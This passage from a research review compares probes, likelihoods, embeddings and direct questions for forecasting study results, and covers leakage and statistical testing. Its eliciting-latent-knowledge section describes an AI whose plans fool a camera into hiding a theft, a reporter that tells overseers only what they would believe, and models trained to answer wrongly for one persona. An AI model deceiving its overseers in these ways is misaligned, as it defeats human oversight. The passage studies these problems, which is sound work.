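The table includes two comparisons from studies of probes on news forecasts and physics problems because these also held the model and the items fixed.

| Study and items | Which did better | Difference | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Levy, language tasks | Token probabilities over questions | Better in nearly every case | Neither |
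| Wang and colleagues, grammar | Probe over likelihood | BLiMP AUROC 0.71–0.79 against 0.58–0.62 | Probe only |
| Wang and colleagues, grammar | Probe over questions | More accurate for every model and dataset | Probe had tens of thousands, questions a few |
| Wang and colleagues, plausibility | Likelihood over grammar probe | Clearly better | Probe only, and for a different task |
| Schoess and von Wangenheim, activity in time series | Probe over the model's forecast | Better in 29 of 30 cases, with median gains of 0.006–0.082 | Probe only |
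| Schoess and von Wangenheim, the same series | LightGBM on raw data over probe | Better in 17 cases, worse in 7 | Both |
| Ma and colleagues, protein mutations | Trained predictor over likelihood | 0.686 against 0.535 with 5% of the labels | Predictor only |
| Brixi and colleagues, BRCA1 coding changes | Trained network over untrained scores | AUROC of 0.94 for the network | Network only |
| Sarfati and colleagues, news forecasts | Neither probe nor stated confidence | Probe's AUROC of 0.756 was no higher | Probe, and the model had training in forecasting |
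| Mishra and colleagues, physics problems | No clear difference between probe and token probabilities | AUROC 0.760 against 0.727 | Both |

In nearly every row where a trained readout clearly beat another readout of the same model, it had labels that the other lacked, or far more labels. The main exception is in Schoess and von Wangenheim, where the probes also beat a classifier trained on the models' outputs, on three datasets.

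The likelihood channel needs several inputs for each receptor study to benefit from labels the way a probe does. A regression fitted to a single likelihood gap per study can correct the gap's calibration, but it can't improve the ranking of the studies, except by reversing it. For R, the inputs could be the gaps under different wordings, the gap after a generic lead-in, and the probability of "no difference". Comparing a regression on those numbers with a probe trained on the same studies would be much fairer.

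## Whether models encode more than they state

Suppose a probe on a model's hidden states predicts the results of receptor studies correctly 75% of the time, while the same model's written answers are right 65% of the time. This gap shows that the model encodes more about receptors than it states only if the 65% comes from the best question anyone can put to the model, since a badly worded question could produce the same gap. The extra ten points also must not come from what the probe learned from its training labels.

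Defined this way, the claim can be shown to be wrong. It is wrong if a better prompt raises the accuracy of the written answers to 75%, because the model could then state everything the probe found. It is also wrong if a classifier trained on the same labels reaches 75% using only the model's outputs, because training on the labels then explains the gap. Nobody can try every possible question, so a gap shows only that the probe is more accurate than the model's answers to the questions tried so far.

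### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. A forecast could look good because the plan involves tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. The predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations to forecast the false picture correctly. The researchers want to train a reporter, an extra component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

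People can only supply training answers for scenes they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator converts the predictor's calculations into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, which is when the answer matters most. If people mislabel some training scenes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes.

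A probe for unresolved findings has the same problem, except that its labels come from journals instead of human judges. It may learn what the model has inferred about a receptor, or what journals usually report about receptors of that kind. Suppose nine in ten training studies report weaker memory, but the drugs actually have that effect in only half. A probe that tracked the real effects perfectly would disagree with at least 40 of every 100 labels, while a probe that tracked what gets published could match them all, so training would favour the second probe.

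The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one way to detect a reporter that is a human simulator. Such a reporter has to contain a description of how people think, so a second model should predict human behaviour better when given the reporter's internal activity. A linear probe's only internal activity is its weighted sum, but a researcher could check whether that sum also predicts a study's journal or sample size. A strong relationship would be a warning that the probe had learned about publishing.

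### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to avoid any problems caused by labels by doing without them. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For the receptor study, the researcher would write the question "Does blocking R weaken fear memory?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and do the same for many other questions. The model processes each text, and the researcher records a hidden state. To remove the obvious difference between the two groups, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then turns the two states for each question into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is correct, and p⁻, the probability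 that "No" is correct. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It is also zero if the probe gives 0.5 for every answer, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

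Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after a correction that made each answer equally common. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The correction alone closed about half the gap between the models' answers and CCS, which is a good reason to improve the question before attributing the gap to extra information in the hidden states.

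They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop rather than the errors in it. The result therefore may not show that UnifiedQA imitated the errors while still representing the truth internally.

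CCS does not indicate which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test questions and kept the better one. This uses very little information from the labels. For R, however, the choice determines whether the prediction is "weakens", and a researcher would have to make it using older studies.

### Why consistency does not identify truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss fits any yes-or-no property of the questions equally well. Take a property with nothing to do with memory, such as whether the receptor's name starts with a vowel. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

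L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

No probe, including one that detects the truth, can have a lower loss than the useless probe in the proof. The proof does not show that training would find the useless probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. In practice, the probe that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds depends on which properties stand out in the hidden states.

The researchers therefore added properties and checked whether CCS found them. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and gave these to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. CCS then told positive reviews from negative ones no better than chance, and in many runs it perfectly separated the reviews by the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt stated what someone called Alice thought of the review, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The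 probe may only have checked whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end, without representing her opinion.

Scientific abstracts often contain sentences like the one about Alice. An abstract on receptor R might begin with the claim that blockers of related receptors weaken fear memory, and CCS might learn to detect that claim. Burns and colleagues subtract averages, which removes only the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining difference may not reflect knowledge either.

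The wording of the prompt mattered too. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, CCS and two simpler methods did better when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally. One of the simpler methods ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the paired hidden states differ most. It usually gave the same predictions as CCS, so the consistency loss seems to add little.

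Another weakness of CCS for forecasting is that the second term of its loss penalises justified uncertainty. If the evidence on R supports a 70% chance of weakening, the right probabilities are p⁺ = 0.7 and p⁻ = 0.3, which give a loss of 0.09. Certainty either way gives a loss of zero. That may suit settled questions, such as whether cats are mammals, but forecasts of experiments should often be uncertain.

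### Models trained to answer wrongly

Farquhar and colleagues could not be sure what their models had worked out internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this easier to check in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by deliberately training models to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but contained a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob's answers treated a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

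The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They measured how much of the difference between Bob's answers and the truth a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each probe was scored by its AUROC against the correct answers. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, which is the floor, and a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best type of probe reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from floor to ceiling. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89% of the difference.

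These probes were trained on labels, but only for prompts where the model answered truthfully. They still gave correct answers on Bob's prompts, so the models must have represented the truth similarly in both kinds of prompt. Probes on the later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's errors instead, so a researcher who wants something other than the model's answer has reason to try the middle layers first.

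CCS was less successful. It recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Adding Bob's questions made it worse, although a method without labels is supposed to have the advantage of learning from questions nobody can answer.

This is good evidence that a model's answers can differ from what its hidden states represent, but it does not meet the stricter definition of encoding more than the model states. The best question here is the same one with "Bob" changed to "Alice", and on that version the models scored about as high as the ceiling of 0.87, above the probe's 0.79. The researchers had also trained each model to produce the correct answers, which may have made the truth easier to find. No comparable training exists for R, because nobody has the correct answer.

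### Facts a model encodes but does not say

Later work looked for gaps that nobody had deliberately created. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 answers that a model had written to the same question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this initial evidence and set out a more demanding test.

They point out that a probe may detect that an answer is wrong without the model encoding the right one. They therefore pair correct answers with wrong answers to the same question, and define K for that question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. They say a model has hidden knowledge if K is higher for some score based on its hidden states than for every score based on its token probabilities. Under this definition, a likelihood comparison that did better than the model's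 written answer would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

The researchers asked about 1,700 questions on who a person had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model graded them. The researchers added the correct answer if it was missing, then compared a linear probe with three external scores: the likelihood of the answer, its likelihood adjusted for length, and the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

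The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. It beat the best external score by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a likelihood of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Likelihood ranked three of the pairs correctly, the "True" question five, and the probe all eight.

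Gekhman and colleagues call ranking every pair correctly "perfect knowledge", but the name is too strong for this example. The probe rated its top answer, "Volvo Buses", more likely wrong than right, giving it a 0.465 probability of being correct.

In about 7% of questions, none of the 1,000 written answers was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it. The effect on accuracy shows how much of this a user could actually obtain:

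| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's most likely token at each step | 21.2% |
| Highest likelihood among the written answers | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among the written answers | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added to the list | 32.0% |

Without help, the probe improved on likelihood by 1.4 percentage points. The larger gain requires someone to put the correct answer on the list.

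Part of that larger gain may come from the wording of the added answers. The correct answers in the probe's training data all matched the text of the reference database, while the model generated the wrong ones at a setting that made its output unusually random. The answers added during testing also came from the database, so the probe may have learned to recognise the way names appear in the database. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this.

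### Three other explanations of a gap

Poor questions can explain at least some of the knowledge that appears hidden. Gekhman and colleagues did not try to find the best prompt, and they acknowledge that a carefully written one might do much better. Asking the model whether an answer was "True" beat both likelihood scores in every comparison. It is also why Llama's gap was only 14%, so changing the question removed much of that model's apparent hidden knowledge. Their prompts also asked for an answer with no other text, which ruled out written reasoning. For R, the comparison should include several wordings, the option to reason, and a reminder of relevant facts, since such reminders improved predictions on SciPredict even when the models could already recall the facts.

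Instruction tuning could also create a gap by changing what a model says without changing what it represents. Fine-tuning had this effect on Mallen and colleagues' models. It changed their answers to Bob's prompts, but a probe trained on the correct answers in those prompts still had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. Luo and colleagues' chat models, which scored slightly below the base models on BrainBench, may be a milder case.

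But extra training can also close a gap. In the results of Burns and colleagues, the difference between a labelled probe and the model's corrected answers was much smaller for the two models with extra training in answering questions, UnifiedQA and T0:

| Model | Model's answers | Probe with labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 78.1% | 22.1 points |
| T5 | 58.8% | 84.6% | 25.8 points |
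| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 89.8% | 9.4 points |
| T0 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 points |

T0's result is partly an artefact, because its training included nine of the ten sets of questions and some of the test items. Even so, the pattern suggests that GPT-J and T5 had not learned to give answers in the required form, rather than that they were withholding them. Gekhman and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their study can't show whether tuning widened or narrowed the gap. Running the same probe and external scores on the base versions would show which.

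The knowledge may also come from the probe's training rather than from the model. Gekhman and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by removing test questions from the training data and, for marriages, making sure that nobody the training questions asked about was the answer to a test question. But the probe could still have learned from about 2,000 labelled examples how to weigh several weak signals, while the external scores had no training. A fairer comparison would be with a regression that combined the three external scores and was trained on the same examples. It would use only token probabilities, so it would count as external under their definition, and the probe would have to outperform it.

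### When writing produces the answer

A model's written answer sometimes contains more than its hidden states did when it began to write. The model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, and a long problem may need more steps than that. By writing out an intermediate result, the model can use it in later steps.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how much this helps on 25 tasks. They had two models either answer immediately or reason in writing first. The table shows some of the results.

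| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, immediate | Llama, with reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B, immediate | Qwen, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| Causal judgement | 53% | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Recommending a film | 63% | 53% | 66% | 60% |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 46% | 69% | 52% | 77% |

The largest gains came on tasks that required calculation. Predicting whether blocking R weakens memory is probably more like causal judgement, where reasoning made little difference, but predicting the percentage of time the mice freeze could involve several steps.

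A model that often answers incorrectly without reasoning may still encode the correct answer in its first hidden state, and Mehrafarin and Konstas looked for a way to recover it. They took hidden states from the written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, at the end of the prompt that asked for an immediate answer. Some of these states led to the correct answer. For each question, the researchers calculated a direction from the average unsuccessful state towards the average successful one. They then rotated the last hidden state of the prompt onto that direction and let the model answer. Average accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, higher than with full reasoning, and the model wrote only about 19 tokens.

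This doesn't prove that the answer was there before the model began to reason, because the method needs the correct answer to sort the successful states from the unsuccessful ones. On a yes-or-no question, choosing the states that produce the right answer could mean choosing those that push the model towards "yes" whenever "yes" is right. The full rotation also replaces the direction of the original hidden state and keeps only its length, so the result depends heavily on information from the later reasoning. When the researchers averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy fell back to 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. A researcher studying R has no correct answer with which to build a direction, so this method could not produce a forecast.

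On other tasks, the hidden states contain much of the information about the model's final answer before it begins reasoning. Ashok and May trained probes on the hidden states from the prompt alone, and on one set of school science questions, a probe predicted the model's final choice 88% of the time. Across 27 sets of questions on several kinds of task, they skipped the reasoning whenever such a probe was confident, which cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The probes were less reliable when the model went on to write a longer answer, as one would expect if longer reasoning changes the outcome more often.

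A fair test on R should therefore probe hidden states both before and after the reasoning. If a probe on the prompt does worse than the final written answer, but a probe at the end of the reasoning does as well as that answer, writing out the reasoning probably produced the prediction. In that case, the later probe has found nothing that the model didn't state.

### From recorded facts to unknown results

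The manufacturer of the Volvo B58 was probably somewhere in Gemma's training text, so a wrong answer can be a failure to retrieve it. The model cannot retrieve R. It can have an expectation about R only if it combines what it learned about similar receptors, drugs and experiments, and it might not do this while processing a description of the study. Burns and colleagues similarly note that CCS requires the model to be actively evaluating whether a statement is true. A researcher should therefore end the description with a question about the result before recording the hidden state.

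One step in the work on facts does not carry over to predicting study results. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, because they wanted examples where it encoded the answer. This works when lucky guesses are rare, as with the name of someone's spouse, but they are common when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose a model has useful information about 40 of 100 studies, predicts all of those correctly, and guesses on the other 60. It will be right about 70 times, about 30 of them by luck. Nobody could tell which predictions were lucky, so the probe would learn from many cases where the model encoded nothing useful.

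When asked for a fact, a model may never write the correct name among thousands of possible ones. This difficulty doesn't arise with R, because a researcher can list every outcome in the question and the model only has to choose between them. Any advantage for the hidden states would therefore have to come from distinguishing the options more accurately than the model's stated answer does.

In Sarfati and colleagues' news forecasts, where nobody could have recorded the answer in advance, the probe had no such advantage over the model's stated confidence. The model's extra training in forecasting may have brought its stated confidence closer to its internal estimates, so a general-purpose model might show a larger gap. So far, the evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger for recorded facts than for future events.

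It is also unclear whether a model trained on papers would represent a drug's true effect separately from the effect that papers report. Training a model to predict the next word of an abstract rewards it for representing what authors write, and for representing the truth only where the truth affects the text, for example when a large replication fails. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups, because this helps them predict what those groups write. Scientists in a field would be one such group.

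A researcher could look for this difference by changing the prompt, much as Mallen and colleagues did with the names "Alice" and "Bob". One prompt would describe the R study as an ordinary journal article with ten mice per group, and the other would describe it as a registered report with 100 per group. If the model gave "weakens" a probability of 90% in the first case and 55% in the second, it would have stated a difference between what gets published and what careful studies find. A probe would then show that the model encoded more about R than it stated only if it improved on the second answer.

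## How leaked answers and unequal effort distort a comparison

Suppose the likelihood channel and direct questions would each be right on 65% of 200 findings without leaks, but preprints revealed 60 of the results before the model's training cutoff. If the likelihoods reflect all 60 leaked results and the written answers reflect only 30, the scores become 75.5% and about 70%. The likelihood channel appears to be five points better only because it picked up more of the leaked results.

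### How an answer reaches each channel

A preprint or conference abstract about R affects the likelihood channel most directly, because its wording often resembles the abstract in the test. The memorisation check on BrainBench could miss text that appeared only once in training, so a model that passes such a check may still have been trained on the preprint or conference abstract.

Embeddings can carry later knowledge if the encoder's training text is newer than the papers it embeds, as may have happened with ForeSCITE. *SciTBERT* (2026), which introduces encoders for scientific text with fixed training dates, points out that citations can have the same effect. Some encoders learn to give similar vectors to papers when one cites the other, so the vector for a 2021 paper on R could move towards fear memory research because a 2024 paper cited it.

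One solution is to use an encoder trained on nothing later than the forecast date. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) trains a separate encoder for each year, and excludes its all-years encoder from a test on future citations because that encoder contains later information. Researchers who start from an existing model often can't do this because they don't know when its training data ends. *Hakken* (2026), a system for predicting discoveries, uses a language model with no specified cutoff. Its developers therefore can't rule out leakage, though they think it is very unlikely.

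A probe can learn a test answer from its training labels. If the test includes a 2025 study and the training set includes a 2026 replication of it, the probe has in effect trained on the test. Labels that postdate the model's cutoff are acceptable if they come from different findings that predate those in the test, but they still give the probe recent information that an untuned model lacks when prompted. Fine-tuning on recent examples gives a model the same advantage.

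A prompted model can recall the result, or find it if it has a search tool. The question can also reveal the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a question written in 2021, asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, being used to test a model in 2025. A model that could tell it was 2025 could rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They also found that simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one set that researchers had generated from news reports. A question about R written from a published abstract could contain similar clues, which would be available in all four channels.

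A model's stated training cutoff is not enough to determine which findings are safe to use. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and some cover only the first stage of training. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models on recent events, puts the boundaries for Gemma 3 27B at February 2023 and May 2024, while the model's developer gives August 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. For an open model, using only findings published after its release is safer still, because its weights don't change after that date.

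### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Findings published after a new model's release are scarce, so some researchers use older ones and tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this method on nine models with about 470 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 questions had been resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 after the latest. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

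They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions. Human forecasters scored similarly on the older questions (0.232) and the newer ones (0.243), so difficulty explains little of the remaining gap.

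A comparison of two models also suggests that leaked answers improve scores. On questions resolved in late 2024, GPT-5.1, with a training cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to around the end of the year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). DeepSeek did not have this advantage on questions resolved after both cutoffs.

Checking the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. More than 98% of it contained no reference to later events, but the models still did better on the older questions. The gap was larger for models trained specifically to reason.

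The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage. Few people write about a receptor study, so the instruction might work fairly well for R. But a researcher could confirm this only by comparing the results with findings published after the cutoff, and using those findings would make the instruction unnecessary. The instruction would also be hard to apply equally to every channel, since it has no effect on a stored word vector.

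A model with no memory of the result can still be misled by memories of similar events. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models to recall how past prediction markets had resolved, then to forecast other markets. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past markets and checked what the model remembered about them. Compared with a partly correct memory, each wrong one was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in the forecast's squared error, and each missing one with an increase of about 0.007.

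This is a correlation, and thin coverage of a subject in the training data could cause both the recall errors and the forecast errors. The outcomes of markets that were still open were also unknown, so the researchers had to compare those forecasts with market prices. The method could still help with R. A researcher could ask the model about ten older receptor studies and treat its forecast with more caution if it gets their results wrong.

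### Search results that contain the answer

Many forecasting tests let a model search the web but limit the results to pages from before a chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked this method on about 390 resolved questions. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer.

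Some pages had changed since the date the search engine gave them. For example, a missile-launch database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Some old articles had sidebars linking to recent news. Similarly, a scientific journal's page for a 2021 paper on R might list the 2025 study that cites it, with a title that states the result.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer. Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching in this test came from leakage.

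*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make such tests reliable. The system accepts a question for a given model only if the model's recorded cutoff is no later than the forecast date and the answer came out after that date. It limits searches by date, and a second model then removes results that contain later information. This second model never receives the question or its answer, so it can't remove a page simply because the page supports the right answer.

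They tested four models on 300 questions under three conditions. The models scored 41 to 45 points out of 100 without search, 56 to 61 with dated and filtered search, and 72 to 73 with dated search alone. Removing the filter added at least 12.6 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model set-ups in their main test. Leaked answers account for only part of this increase, because the filter also removes legitimate pages, such as announcements of future events.

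Filtered search helped these models a lot, whereas clean pages didn't help in El Lahib and colleagues' test. The cutoff dates may explain the difference. El Lahib and colleagues allowed pages only up to the date each question opened, while Ma and colleagues allowed them up to the day before the answer came out, when much more was known. For R, a cutoff one day before publication would be too late, because a university might issue a press release before the paper appears.

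An audit found leaked facts in 1.37% of the filtered search results. The share of affected forecasts could be higher, because each forecast can draw on several results. With eight results per forecast and leaks spread evenly, about one forecast in ten would draw on a leaked fact. Turning search off is simpler and makes the comparison of channels fairer, because the other three channels can't search.

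### Models trained only on older text

Training a model from scratch on text from before a fixed date removes most of these problems and provides years of later findings for testing. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built a series of models with 4 billion weights and a cutoff at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They conclude that a date limit costs very little ability. Their own results are less encouraging for science:

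| Model | Easier school science | Harder school science | Everyday physical reasoning | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date-limited model, 4 billion weights, 2024 | 54.4% | 35.1% | 78.9% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 72.2% | 38.3% | 74.8% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 81.8% | 54.9% | 80.0% | 69.2% |

On average, the date-limited model matches a Gemma model a quarter of its size, and does worse on science questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. The date limit can't be the reason, because the date-limited model's training text ends later than Gemma's stated cutoff of August 2024. The main drawback of a date-limited model therefore seems to be that a research group has to train it with far fewer resources than a large company has.

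Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, provide further evidence that the date itself matters little. They trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion weights and about 2,000 hours of GPU time. The 2013 model averaged 39.4% on their tests and the 2024 model 41.8%.

A model's weakness may affect some methods more than others. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes date-limited chat models that won only 13% to 17% of comparisons with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, itself a small model. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), by the same researchers, argues that a regression fitted to a model's outputs can compensate for its poorer grasp of language. If so, using a date-limited model would hurt direct questions more than probes. Likelihoods may also hold up well, since the small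 GPT-2 models that Luo and colleagues trained only on neuroscience papers up to 2022 matched experts on BrainBench.

Later knowledge can leak into a model even when its training text is carefully limited by date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on text dated before 1931, but it still learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old documents can have wrong dates or modern introductions. The researchers also used recent Claude models to train talkie for conversation, which influenced its behaviour. Yan and colleagues avoided this influence by building their instruction data from each year's own documents and limiting the answers to words from the source, plus common function words.

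A series of models trained up to different dates can also measure leakage. Yan and colleagues had their models classify news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, then checked the next day's returns. When they used a model trained only up to the previous year, a typical increase in the signal went with an extra return of 0.283%. When they used the 2024 model for every year, this rose to 0.330%. A researcher could run all four channels on the 2019 and 2024 models of one series and test them on findings from 2020 to 2024. The channel that improved most would probably be the one most affected by leakage, although the later model may also have better general knowledge of the field.

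### Giving every channel the same effort

A probe chosen from forty layers has an unfair advantage over a single untested question. Suppose the question and the probes on all forty layers each have a true accuracy of 70%. On 200 findings, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best probe would score about 77% on average. The real advantage would be smaller because the layers' errors are correlated, but it would still come from luck.

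The researcher should therefore choose the question's wording, the solved examples and the amount of reasoning using the same separate set of findings used to choose the layer. The researcher also needs to choose how to word the outcomes for the likelihood channel and which query phrase to use for the embedding channel. Each channel should get a similar number of attempts.

More reasoning does not always improve results, so different amounts of it need testing too. In Ma and colleagues' forecasts, GPT-5.4 scored 6.3 points higher with a high reasoning setting, while Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.3 points higher with reasoning switched on. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 7.1 points higher on its low setting than on its default.

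Every channel should also have access to the same labels. If the probe trains on 400 studies with known results, the same 400 should be available as examples in the prompt, for fine-tuning the model, and for training a regression on likelihood gaps. Comparing the channels without labels is also useful, because some fields have no suitable past studies.

Computing time is harder to equalise, because a probe needs the model to process a description only once, while twenty reasoned answers may require tens of thousands of tokens. A researcher could report each channel's accuracy at several levels of computing time. If direct questions are more accurate only when they use a thousand times as much, a laboratory ranking a million compounds might still choose the probe.

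### When a five-point lead could be luck

Suppose a fair test on 200 findings gives the probe 162 correct predictions and the direct question 152, or 81% against 76%. Since both channels predict the same findings, the researcher can count how often they were right together:

| | Question right | Question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 138 | 24 |
| Probe wrong | 14 | 24 |

Only the 38 findings on which exactly one channel was right can separate the two. If the channels were equally accurate, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

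z = (24 − 14) / √(24 + 14) = 10 / 6.16 ≈ 1.62

This gives a p-value of about 0.1, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the channels were equally good. An exact calculation for such small counts gives 0.14. The 95% interval for the probe's lead runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the test doesn't establish which channel is better.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different findings would give a z of only 1.22, so pairing makes the test more sensitive. But 200 findings are still too few. If the true lead is five points and the channels disagree as often as they do here, the test would need about 600 findings for an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% level.

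Comparing four channels takes six pairwise comparisons, which increases the chance of a false result. A simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, for each. Findings from the same paper or about the same receptor are not independent, so the researcher can resample whole groups of related findings when calculating the interval.

### A protocol for all four channels

The researcher needs an open model with both a base and an instruction-tuned version. Every channel should run on both, because likelihoods may work better on the base version and direct questions on the instruction-tuned one. All the findings should come from after the model's release. The researcher trains on the earliest findings, chooses settings on later ones and tests on the latest, keeping all studies of a given receptor in the same set. Biomedicine has enough papers for this, since Chang and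 colleagues collected 236,057 conclusions published after their March 2023 cutoff. Checking even 600 test findings by hand would still take a lot of work.

For each finding, every channel receives the same description of the study and the same three possible outcomes. For R, these are less freezing, more freezing and no clear difference. The best source for the description is a protocol written before the experiment, because its authors could not hint at a result they didn't yet know. The researcher removes any prediction from the protocol and checks for preprints, conference abstracts and press releases.

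| Channel | Without labels | With the same 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Similarity between the description and each written outcome | A classifier on the description's vector |
| Likelihood | Probability of each outcome, averaged over several wordings | A regression on the likelihood gaps |
| Linear probe | Not possible in the usual form | A classifier on the hidden state from the chosen layer |
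| Direct generation | Stated probability of each outcome, averaged over repeated answers | The same, with solved examples or fine-tuning |

If the embedding channel uses labels, it also becomes a kind of probe, so researchers should fix an embedding method, such as an average over all tokens in the last layer, in advance.

The baselines should include the most common outcome in the training set, a text classifier trained on the same 400 studies, and a count of earlier papers on each receptor. Control tasks and a copy of the model with random weights provide checks on the probe. Experts should also make predictions from the same descriptions, without searching.

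To tell whether a channel predicts what is true or what gets published, the test set should contain both ordinary papers and registered reports, which are more likely to include null results. If a channel predicts an effect equally often for both kinds of study but is much less accurate on the registered reports, it is probably predicting what journals usually publish.

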